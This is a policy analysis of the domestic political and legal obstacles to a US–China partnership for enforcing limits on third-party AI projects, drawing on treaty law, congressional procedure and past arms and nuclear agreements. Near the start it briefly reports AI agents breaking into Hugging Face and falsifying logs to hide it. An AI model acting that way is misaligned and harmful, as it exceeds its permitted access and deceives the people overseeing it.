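# Domestic political barriers to a US–China AI enforcement partnership

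## What joint enforcement would require, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its main rival in the field. American officials, and Chinese ones in vaguer terms, have also begun to talk about the risk that a criminal group, a company or a third country might build or run a dangerous system that neither government controls. Such an effort is a third-party AI project. Joint enforcement means the United States and China acting together, or in parallel by agreement, to stop or restrict one.

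The United States and China have no AI enforcement partnership, and neither president has announced a plan for one. Distrust between the two governments is the obvious reason, but domestic barriers would remain even if both leaders wanted one. An American president would still need money, legal powers and political backing from a Congress in which both parties regard China as a rival to counter. The Chinese leader would still need the support of the Communist Party's security bodies and would have to answer to nationalist opinion.

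Two worries gave joint enforcement some urgency in 2026. In July, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The firm behind those agents was American, so Washington can act against it without Beijing. Models that anyone can download are harder to deal with, because a group can use one without training its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with Beijing, warned that Chinese models with 80 or 90 percent of the capability of American ones might become available without safeguards anywhere in the world, according to the Arabic account of his interview in El Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر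 الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة"*.

### A ladder of four demands

Joint enforcement could range from a telephone call to a raid, so it helps to sort the possible commitments by how much they require of each government. In a hypothetical case, a criminal group rents computing power in a third country and uses it to adapt a downloaded model for breaking into hospital networks.

The most limited form of cooperation would be for the two governments to warn each other. If Beijing detected intrusions, for example, it would call Washington and describe what it had seen. This would require a hotline, competent staff at each end and an agreement on which incidents warrant a call, but neither government would have to act on a warning.

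Sharing information about the group's project would require much more. One government would have to tell the other what it knows about where the servers are, who pays for them and which model the group started from. Much of that would come from spying, and a well-informed recipient could work out how the sender got it. The two governments would also have to agree that the group threatens them both.

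Next, the two governments together stop chip sales to the data centre, freeze the group's money and put pressure on the host country. This is the first step that burdens people at home, since exporters lose orders and officials need legal authority for each measure. Both governments have to act, because a group that loses its American supplier will otherwise turn to a Chinese one, or the reverse.

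The most drastic form of joint enforcement is shutting down a site. The host country's police might raid it at the request of both Washington and Beijing, or the two governments might disable the machines themselves through a cyber operation or, at the extreme, by force. They would have to agree on who acts, on whose territory and under what law. Each leader would then have to defend acting with the country's chief rival.

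Even the least demanding form of cooperation, notifying each other of serious AI incidents, would depend on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to set up a domestic system requiring big AI developers to disclose such incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably to assign technical staff to the work. Trump, however, has rejected new federal rules for the industry and prefers self-regulation with independent auditors under a nonbinding accord, El Balad reported. Without a disclosure requirement, the US government might learn of an incident only from news reports and be unable to alert Beijing sooner.

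### The record from Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. The delegations compared views on AI risk. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a real commitment, but a political one with no means of verification. It does not belong on the ladder because each side was making a promise about its own arsenal.

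Trump and Xi discussed ways to collaborate on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to KBC's *US and China discuss AI safety plan ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, but the resulting deal was on trade, with purchases of Boeing jets and farm goods in return for lower tariffs.

The Washington summit in September produced the first named AI arrangement, the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to excerpts from the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Super intelligence is Trump's preferred word for AI. Beijing calls the talks the China–US AI Dialogue, although a Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the American wording, as Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reported. The two governments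 also agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other directly of serious AI incidents and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

The incident channel belongs on the lowest rung, and for some time it was only an intention. The day after the fact sheet came out, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would tell the other. A week later, the headline on Bessent's interview with Axios, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026), still presented the system as a future proposal. The News, in *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*, described Bessent as proposing a procedure on the assumption that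 Beijing would agree. American officials had also narrowed the channel's scope from the start. Bessent wanted notification of national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that American export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI.

By 10 November Bessent was promising a little more, telling the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This exchange would go beyond a hotline because it would happen routinely, not only after an accident. But it would still concern how each country handles its own models, while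 the ladder's second rung requires information about what third parties are building.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The most definite result on AI was a military one. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides read the agreement as Bessent does, it extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. Like the Lima statement, it governs the two countries' own forces. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence but describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes pointed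 out in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese side also reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and a plan for steadier relations, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* did not call any of it a major breakthrough.

A fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14–15 December. Reuters listed tariff cuts and the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting. Beijing's pressing concern before Miami is chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese users rent remotely. Coordinated pressure on a third party would require much the same controls, but Washington currently applies them to China, the partner it would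 need.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council staffer, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States leads in AI while China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that countries in that position do not readily accept limits on themselves. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also expected no breakthrough in November, but she thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. It is not yet clear who is right. In two and a half years of talks, the governments have made promises about their own weapons and agreed to warn each other, but they have not announced that they will share information on anyone else's AI projects or act against them.

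### Non-state actors in the September talks

The talks came closest to addressing third parties in September, though only as something Washington hoped to discuss. On 7 September, two weeks before the preparatory meeting, Reuters reported that the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks (*US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Bessent then met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that he wanted to start discussing protocols so that both sides could agree on the leading AI dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors, and cyber non-state actors" (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

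Bessent went further in the Axios interview in early October. According to El Balad, he said the discussions had covered several risks, including the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological threats. Both accounts come from Bessent, who had called the talks very successful and had reason to make them sound substantial. The report on the New York meeting by Xinhua, China's state news agency, ran in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). It has one sentence on AI and does not mention non-state actors. The rest of the report is about trade and is just as bland, so the omission is weak evidence that He Lifeng objected. Xinhua did report that Xi told Trump at the summit a few days later that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI. "Misuse" could include use by criminals and terrorists, but it could just as easily include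 American use of AI against China.

The reports are right that the American side raised non-state actors, but there is no sign of an agreement about them. Even the protocols Bessent had in mind would only have produced a common list of dangers, which is necessary for sharing information on a named group but still some way short of it.

US–China cooperation against drug trafficking and against telecommunications and online fraud is a more encouraging precedent. In these fields, American and Chinese police already work against private criminals whom both governments want stopped. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi praised this cooperation at Shenzhen and said it could go deeper, though Global Times is a Party newspaper with good reason to present relations warmly. Unlike a telephone scam gang, however, an AI project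 might have strategic value to one or both governments.

### What the two presidents have said

Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some "bad elements" that need careful handling, according to *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (A News, 2026). Before the September summit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic and that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", adding that this was China's position too, according to Mint. After the summit, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead.

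A narrow reading of the APEC speech leaves room for joint enforcement, because two powers stopping a criminal group's project is not global regulation and need not slow any American laboratory. But the two powers would have to define a dangerous project, and any definition precise enough to justify a raid on someone else's data centre would raise the question of why it should not also apply to OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A president who opposes "anything to control" the technology would have to answer that question in front of his own supporters.

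By contrast, Xi said in Washington that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. In Shenzhen he asked for stronger communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, which is the closest either president has come to calling for joint prevention. He named no target or method. The request is part of a wider campaign for shared rules, which Xi has also pressed at China's own AI conference and among developing countries. When American technology executives called for a slower pace in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". Beijing's support for coordination evidently does not extend to slowing down its own firms.

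### The two-level game

Even if the presidents agreed, each would still need consent at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of this problem in his 1988 article "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics". He described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign counterpart and with people at home at the same time. Putnam called all the deals that a country's domestic players would accept its win-set. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

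For Putnam, consent could come through any domestic process, formal or informal, that a leader must get through to make an agreement hold. One of his examples was Japan in 1930, where the military claimed a special say over a treaty limiting navies. His model can therefore cover the Chinese Communist Party as well as the US Congress. Outsiders can count votes in Congress, but they have to guess what the Party's security bodies would accept.

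A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates how domestic politics can limit a deal. On a scale from 0 (only a hotline) to 100 (joint shutdown), the American president would accept any deal up to 70 and the Chinese leader any deal up to 60. Without domestic constraints, they could agree on anything up to 60 and might well settle near that limit, which would mean at least coordinated pressure. But Congress will tolerate nothing above 30, and the Party's security bodies nothing above 25. The leaders can therefore agree only on deals up to 25, perhaps some sharing of information on particular groups, which is less than half of their original range.

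The analysis so far unrealistically assumes that every player would accept a deal as limited as a hotline. Members of Congress might refuse to support any deal below a certain level, arguing that a hotline flatters Beijing and gets nothing in return. The table raises the minimum they would accept and keeps everything else the same.

| Least that Congress thinks worth having | Deals that everyone accepts |
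|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 25 |
| 10 | 10 to 25 |
| 20 | 20 to 25 |
| 25 | 25 only |
| 26 or more | none |

At 26, both presidents want the deal and Congress would pass it, but it fails because Beijing's security bodies will accept no more than 25. A deal is possible only if no player's minimum is above another player's maximum. Persuading a player to raise its limit therefore does not raise the ceiling on a deal unless that limit is the lowest. If Congress raised its limit from 30 to 90, the ceiling would still be 25.

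The model also implies that a leader constrained at home can demand better terms by arguing that the legislature will never pass the current ones. Both sides therefore have an incentive to exaggerate their domestic troubles, so a negotiator's complaint about Congress or about public anger in China is poor evidence of what that side could accept. Putnam stressed that leaders can also change these limits by adding something unrelated to the deal to win domestic support. Tariff cuts and farm purchases, the staple of the 2026 summits, are the natural candidates. Ranking measures only by severity overlooks both this and the possibility that Congress would accept a drastic measure against a terrorist group more readily than a mild one against a friendly country's company.

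### Blocked, constrained, reversed

Domestic politics can block, constrain or reverse a deal. A deal is blocked when the two sides reach no agreement, as at 26 in the table, including when a leader expects defeat and never raises the subject. It is constrained when the leaders sign a smaller deal than they wanted, such as 25 instead of 60. It is reversed when it goes through and later collapses. If the presidents sign at 25 and a spying scandal then lowers Congress's limit from 30 to 10, Congress might cut off the money or the next president might let the arrangement lapse. The allegations surrounding the Nvidia chief Jensen Huang in November 2026 show how quickly such a scandal can develop.

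Reversal is the easiest of these to document, because there is an agreement and a date on which it ended. Constraint is the hardest, because showing that domestic politics shrank a deal requires knowing what the leaders would have signed otherwise, and they seldom say. The September summit's result is close to 0 on the scale, which could mean that hostile domestic players cut down a more ambitious plan, or that Trump didn't want one, since he had announced beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject where it was. The 70 in the example is an assumption about some future president, or about Trump after a worse incident than the attack on Hugging Face. Nothing he has said in public so far puts his own limit anywhere near 70.

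## Choosing a legal form in the United States: treaty, statute or presidential commitment

The legal form a US president chooses for a deal with Beijing largely determines who else must agree to it. The forms, from most to least durable, are a treaty, an agreement that Congress approves by statute, an executive agreement and a political commitment. The last two need no vote in Congress, so a president can make them quickly, but the next president can drop them just as fast.

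### Four forms, from the firmest to the loosest

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the House of Representatives has no vote. Senators can attach conditions that shape how the treaty applies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)*. For instance, they might consent to an AI treaty only on the understanding that it places no limit on American laboratories.

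The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. Presidents have filled the gap themselves. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that the president alone has the power to leave treaties, a stronger position than earlier administrations had taken, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*. Congress has since barred presidents from leaving NATO without congressional approval, but no such law protects treaties in general, and courts have usually refused to rule on these disputes. Beijing benefited in 1979, when the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress. They had challenged President Jimmy Carter's decision to end the US defence treaty with Taiwan when he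 recognised the government in Beijing.

A treaty would give Beijing less legal protection than the two-thirds Senate vote suggests. In practice, though, treaties have lasted. *The Ratification Premium*, by the political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, tabulates the Senate votes on arms control treaties since 1945. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty passed by 88–2 in 1972, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93–5 in 1988. Each survived for about thirty years before a president withdrew without asking the Senate. The treaty form is probably only part of the reason they lasted, because a deal that 88 senators support would be fairly safe in any form.

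An agreement approved by statute needs a majority in each house and the president's signature. According to Brookings' *Congress's control over treaties*, most US agreements that other countries would call treaties take this form. Congress can vote on a finished text or authorise the president in advance to negotiate one. A later president who wants to leave faces an extra obstacle, because the statute remains law until Congress repeals it. But Beijing could not count on a hostile president to carry out the law vigorously, and Congress could change the terms whenever it had the votes.

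With an executive agreement, the president binds the United States without a vote on that agreement, relying on authority from the Constitution or an existing law. Recent presidents have used this method expansively. The Congressional Research Service lists trade deals with Japan and Taiwan in 2023 and with the United Kingdom and the European Union in 2025, some binding and some not, that presidents concluded without advance approval from Congress. A later president can end an executive agreement alone. If that president broke the agreement instead, China would have a valid complaint under international law but probably no court in which to obtain a remedy.

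A political commitment is not legally binding. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was one, and the incident channel appears to be another. A later president can stop honoring such a commitment without formally withdrawing. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so a commitment he made in Miami this December could have his support for just over two years, if he didn't change his mind.

### What the president must tell Congress

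A president who avoids a vote still faces some scrutiny. Since 1972 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the executive branch to send Congress its executive agreements. The old reporting rule had two large gaps, because it applied only once an agreement had entered into force, which could be long after signing, and it did not cover non-binding texts.

Congress narrowed both gaps in section 5947 of the defence act for fiscal year 2023. The Secretary of State must now report each month to congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees on texts that officials have signed or concluded and on texts that have taken effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*. The reports must include the texts, their legal authority and any new legislation the administration expects to need (section-by-section summary, Congressional Record, 2022). Officials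 may put sensitive details in a classified annex. The State Department must also publish the texts on its website, with some exceptions, according to the next part of that summary.

These duties now reach some political commitments, which the act calls "qualifying non-binding instruments". A text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy (Congressional Research Service, 2023), or if the chair or ranking member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. The ranking member is the senior member from the minority party, so one of the two always comes from the party opposing the president and can trigger the duty. The definition also covers texts agreed with non-state actors.

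A deal with China to act against AI projects would almost certainly qualify on the first ground. But the act exempts non-binding texts made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. That exemption could cover a joint cyber operation or the sharing of intelligence about a criminal group's servers, the second rung of the ladder. A president could therefore keep the most sensitive parts of joint enforcement out of the monthly report, though the intelligence committees have their own oversight rules. Secrecy would carry a political risk, because members of Congress who learned of such an arrangement from a newspaper would be far less forgiving than those who had read about it in a classified annex.

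None of this gives Congress a veto. Members learn from the report what the president has done, and must then win enough votes to respond.

### Why 34 senators can matter more than 58

The table assumes that all 100 senators and all 435 representatives vote.

| Step | Votes needed | Opponents who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate consent to a treaty | 67 senators | 34 senators |
| Ending Senate debate on a bill | 60 senators | 41 senators |
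| Passing a bill in the House | 218 representatives | 218 representatives |
| Overriding a president's veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives |

Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty that the president wants. Thirty-four can also protect an executive agreement or a political commitment from Congress, because opponents have to pass a law to block it, and if the president vetoes that law, 34 senators are enough to uphold the veto. A president with 40 supportive senators is therefore 27 votes short of approval for a treaty, but has six more than needed to protect an executive agreement or a political commitment.

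Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so absences can lower the number required. In December 2010, 97 senators voted on New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, so it needed 65 votes and received 71. Ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes however many senators are absent.

This arithmetic favours presidents who act alone, because Congress can rarely stop a determined president from starting an arrangement. But that president can rarely force a successor to continue it. After the November elections, a president seeking a treaty would also need votes from a Senate with a new party balance. That balance matters much less for a political commitment, at least until the arrangement needs money, which Congress can refuse to provide or forbid the president to spend.

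### The Iran deal: 42 senators, then one president

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including China, to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. President Barack Obama treated the deal as a political commitment and never sent it to the Senate as a treaty. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that month that treaties had become impossible to pass.

Congress began to claim a role in the Iran nuclear deal before negotiators had agreed on a text. On 27 February 2015 Senator Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced a bill to require a congressional vote on any deal. It drew 21 more sponsors from both parties, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms control advocacy group. After Israel's prime minister spoke to Congress against the negotiations, the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, tried to rush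 the bill to the floor, but he backed down when its Democratic sponsors objected.

On 9 March, 47 Republican senators published a letter, written by Senator Tom Cotton, warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke any agreement Congress had not approved. In Putnam's terms, the senators were telling the foreign side directly that their president's promise was worth little, instead of arguing with him at home. Many Democrats called the letter sabotage, but Cotton's legal point was sound.

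The Senate passed Corker's bill 98–1 on 7 May after eight days of debate, according to the official history in the U.S. Congress' *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015). Cotton cast the only vote against it, arguing that a nuclear agreement with any adversary "should be submitted as a treaty" (Ballotpedia, *Iran nuclear agreement*). The House passed the bill 400–25 on 14 May, and Obama signed it on 22 May. Both majorities were far larger than the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

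The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act covered any nuclear agreement with Iran that committed the United States to action, "regardless of form and whether or not it is legally binding", as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Procedures in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015) puts it. The president had to send the agreement to Congress within five days. Members then had 30 days to review it, or 60 if it arrived between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer break. The bill text published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015), barred the president from easing sanctions that Congress had imposed by law until the review ended. A similar act for AI deals with China would stop presidents from using political commitments to avoid congressional review.

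Yet under the review act, the deal would go ahead unless Congress passed a resolution of disapproval, which Obama was sure to veto. He sent Congress the text on 19 July, and the 60-day review period ran to 17 September, although some members disputed whether he had sent everything the act required.

On 10 September McConnell asked for a simple-majority vote, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, objected. Reid then offered a final vote with a 60-vote threshold, and McConnell objected, according to Senate Democrats' *3:45pm cloture vote on McConnell substitute amendment #2640*. The Senate went ahead with the ordinary vote on ending debate, which failed 58–42. *S.Amdt. 2640, Senate refuses to permit up/down vote on Iran deal* (2015), from the advocacy group Human Rights Voices, reproduces the Senate's entry for that vote, record vote 264. Republicans tried again the following week, and Corker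 told colleagues he knew the procedure could confuse the public, according to the Congressional Record (2015). The last attempt failed on 17 September.

On 11 September, the House voted 162–269 against a bill to approve the deal (Congressional Research Service, *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*, 2015). The deal went ahead although majorities in both houses had now opposed it. The 269 opponents would have fallen short of the 288 votes needed to override a veto with 431 members voting.

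Sanctions relief under the Iran nuclear deal began in January 2016. Less than two and a half years later, on 8 May 2018, President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, which he could do without a vote in Congress. China was also a party to the deal, so its officials saw these events firsthand.

Cotton's side can fairly say that the Iran deal collapsed because Obama promised something the country had not agreed on, and that a treaty vote would have exposed this beforehand. Obama's supporters can answer that a treaty would have failed, since he had the support of 42 senators and would have needed 67. He was choosing between a fragile deal and none, and a president who wants joint enforcement with China may well face the same choice. Whether two years of cooperation would be worth having depends on what it could achieve. Stopping one criminal group might take less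 time, but a promise that could end at the next inauguration would be a poor basis for standing arrangements to monitor such groups.

### The nuclear agreement with China: thirteen years from signature to use

The United States once put a sensitive technology agreement with China through Congress. American firms cannot sell reactors or nuclear fuel to another country unless its government has a cooperation agreement with the United States under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Talks with Beijing began in 1981, and President Ronald Reagan watched officials initial a text there on 30 April 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015). He held it back for over a year while his officials sought assurances that China would not help other countries, especially Pakistan, build nuclear weapons. The two governments signed the agreement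 on 23 July 1985, and Reagan sent it to Congress the next day.

Much of the dispute in Congress concerned what China had promised. Representative Edward Markey testified that the American negotiator, Richard Kennedy, had written down his own classified understanding of Chinese policy. Markey said the Chinese officials would not sign it but had reportedly nodded. Kennedy replied that the Chinese had understood American legal requirements and had said they had no plans to do the things in question. If Markey was right about the nod, a binding agreement depended on something weaker than a political commitment. A similar problem would arise in an AI deal if Beijing promised orally not to help a group on the joint target list.

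Thomas Roberts, acting chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also found a problem with a clause in the agreement that limited Congress's freedom to pass later laws on the subject. No earlier agreement of this kind had such a clause. Congress responded in *Public Law 99-183* (1985), which approved the agreement but made every export to China subject to American law as it stood on the day of the export. The signed agreement therefore did not protect China from later changes in American law.

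That law also required the president to certify, before any export, that the arrangements for checking peaceful use would be effective and that China was not violating American rules against spreading nuclear weapons. The administration then had to wait for 30 days of continuous session of Congress, not counting long recesses. The Senate passed the resolution by voice vote on 21 November 1985 and the House by 307–112 on 11 December. Reagan signed it five days later.

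Reagan never issued the certification for his own agreement, and neither did George H. W. Bush. After the Chinese army killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the House voted 418–0 for a package of sanctions, and a law of February 1990 formally suspended nuclear cooperation and required further certifications.

President Bill Clinton revived the agreement when he wanted a centrepiece for Jiang Zemin's state visit in October 1997. China joined a committee of nuclear exporters and promised in writing to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. American reactor builders lobbied for a market they valued at up to $50 billion. Opponents were still numerous, and the House voted 393–29 to extend the review period to 120 days, but the Senate did not enact the change in time. Clinton issued the certifications on 12 January 1998 (*Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United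 States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*). The review ended on 18 March, almost thirteen years after the signing.

Once in use, the agreement lasted through changes of president until it expired in December 2015. Westinghouse contracted in 2007 to supply four reactors, in a sale announced at $8 billion. The agreement's 30-year replacement took effect easily, although Obama submitted it on 21 April 2015, during the struggle over Iran. Cotton and Senator Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state, introduced a resolution against it on 15 July. The Senate took no action before the review period ended on 31 July, and the Atomic Energy Act lets such an agreement take effect unless Congress passes a law to stop it.

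The Iran deal took effect about six months after signature and lasted under two and a half years. The agreement with China took almost thirteen years to start and then ran for nearly eighteen. A delay that long would defeat the purpose of joint enforcement, because authority that arrived in 2039 could not stop an AI project running in 2026. The comparison also makes the statutory form look slightly more promising for AI enforcement than it is. American companies pushed for the China agreement because they stood to make money from reactor sales, whereas coordinated pressure on a data centre would cost chip exporters business. The agreement remained vulnerable throughout, because approval by statute neither required the president to certify nor prevented Congress from adding conditions.

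A president might try to combine the two by starting with a political commitment and asking Congress to approve it by statute after a successful operation or two. The Iran case suggests asking early. The nuclear deal had worked for over a year when Obama left office, but Congress had never approved it, and his successor withdrew from it.

### What senators charge for their consent

Kerry exaggerated when he said treaties cannot pass, since Obama had won Senate approval for one in 2010. Obama had to make large concessions to get it, and Kreps and colleagues tried to explain why. They start from the old saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that only a politician with a hawkish reputation can make peace with an adversary. They argue that a dove can do it too but has to make more concessions to win ratification, and they call these extra concessions the ratification premium.

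Their argument rests on a formal model, which they then check against four treaties. Each politician weighs spending at home against influence abroad. If m is the share of national resources that the United States gives to defence, f the adversary's share and g the politician's hawkishness, the politician's satisfaction is

U = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f)

Suppose the United States spends 0.30 and the adversary 0.20, and a treaty would lower these to 0.25 and 0.10. If the adversary cheats, it still spends 0.20. These values illustrate the formula and are not data from the article.

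| Politician | No treaty | Both comply | Adversary cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 1.25) | 1.450 | 1.643 | 1.444 |
| Dove (g = 0.80) | 1.180 | 1.321 | 1.194 |

A hawkish president signs a treaty only if the adversary will comply, because being cheated is slightly worse for the hawk than having no treaty. A dovish president is better off signing whether or not the adversary complies. Most senators cannot judge the adversary for themselves, so a hawk's signature reassures them, but they learn nothing about the adversary from a dove's.

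A dovish president can reassure the Senate by winning the endorsement of a senator who knows the subject and is more hawkish than most colleagues. That senator will want something in return, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is still informative when the trade is public, because an expert who believed the adversary would cheat would demand a much larger concession. Other senators can therefore use the size of the concession to judge whether the deal is safe.

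Nixon's 1972 arms agreements passed with 88 votes, after he made concessions to the military that he had mostly planned anyway. Carter signed a second agreement in June 1979 and needed the support of Senator Sam Nunn, who wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent in real terms. Carter announced about 4 percent in December, but gave up on ratification after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed unanimously. Obama's New START was similar and in some respects less ambitious. He promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons when he submitted it. After the Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections, the sum reached $85 billion over ten years. Senator Jon Kyl, the expert whom Obama had courted for more than a year, withdrew his support anyway. Obama then won over Senator Corker, who would write the Iran review act five years later,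 and the treaty passed by 71–26.

Four hand-picked cases cannot prove the model, and Obama's experience shows that a payment does not guarantee the endorsement. But the article implies that as the parties move further apart, the premium rises for presidents whom hawks distrust, giving these presidents more reason to use executive agreements instead. A polarised Congress then votes on fewer deals, and the deals that go ahead without a vote are easier for the next president to reverse.

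Under the model, a president who took a hard line on China would have to concede less to senators to win their support for joint enforcement than one they suspected of wanting good relations on almost any terms. Trump doesn't fit neatly into either group, because he has restricted chip exports but also praised his dealings with Xi. A senator could reasonably wonder whether he wanted an AI deal for its own sake or to help secure a trade deal.

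The kind of concessions a president makes to win senators' votes could be a worse problem. Kreps and colleagues assume for simplicity that the foreign government does not react to what the president promises at home, and note that Moscow seems not to have objected to Carter's or Obama's extra defence spending. Senators wary of China would probably ask for measures aimed directly at Beijing, such as more weapons for Taiwan or tighter chip controls, which are already a pressing complaint there. A president who won 67 votes that way could widen the American win-set but shrink the Chinese one by as much or more.

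## Carrying the deal out: the powers Congress holds at each step

A president can make a political commitment to Xi without a vote in Congress, but the officials who carry it out work under laws that Congress wrote and spend money that Congress provides. This would matter if, for example, American and Chinese agencies separately discovered in March 2027 that a private group had rented a data centre in a third country and was training a model there to attack the software that controls power grids. The training run would finish in six weeks. Both presidents would want to stop it, but the host government would be in no hurry.

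By then Democrats will control both houses of Congress. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Republican president would therefore be explaining a joint operation with China to committees run by Democrats.

### Meeting the Chinese: the Wolf Amendment

Congress has expressly barred only a few offices from working with China. One is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would be an obvious choice to meet the Chinese experts because it advises the president on technical questions.

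Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds the science agencies, put the ban into a spending law of April 2011. It barred the science office and NASA from using the money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with any Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically authorised it. The rider also stopped NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. Such a rider expires with the funding it is attached to, but Congress has renewed this one in its science spending laws ever since.

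The White House tested the ban within weeks. On 4 May 2011 John Holdren, the president's science adviser, told Wolf's subcommittee that he did not think the ban applied to the president's power to conduct negotiations. Two days later his staff began five days of meetings with Chinese officials in Washington, which cost his office about $3,500. In September the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, concluded that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to most, if not all, of this work. It reasoned that the president alone conducts diplomacy and may choose whom to send, so Congress cannot use its control of spending to make that choice for him.

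The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reached the opposite conclusion in October. It declined to judge the constitutional question, because a law passed by both houses and signed by a president is presumed valid until a court rules otherwise. It found that the rider plainly covered the meetings, so the science office could not lawfully spend money on them. The spending therefore also violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not provided.

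No court settled the disagreement. The meetings had cost $3,500, and in November 2011 Congress responded by renewing the ban and cutting the science office's funding by about a third, or roughly $2 million, to $4.5 million.

The renewed ban came with an exception, which Congress has since tightened. In recent versions, the agency must consult the FBI and certify that the activity poses no risk of passing China technology or information with national or economic security implications, and will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found directly involved in human rights violations. The certification must reach the appropriations committees and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity and include the agenda, main participants, place and time. NASA used this procedure in 2023 so that American researchers could apply to study rock that a Chinese probe had brought back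 from the Moon.

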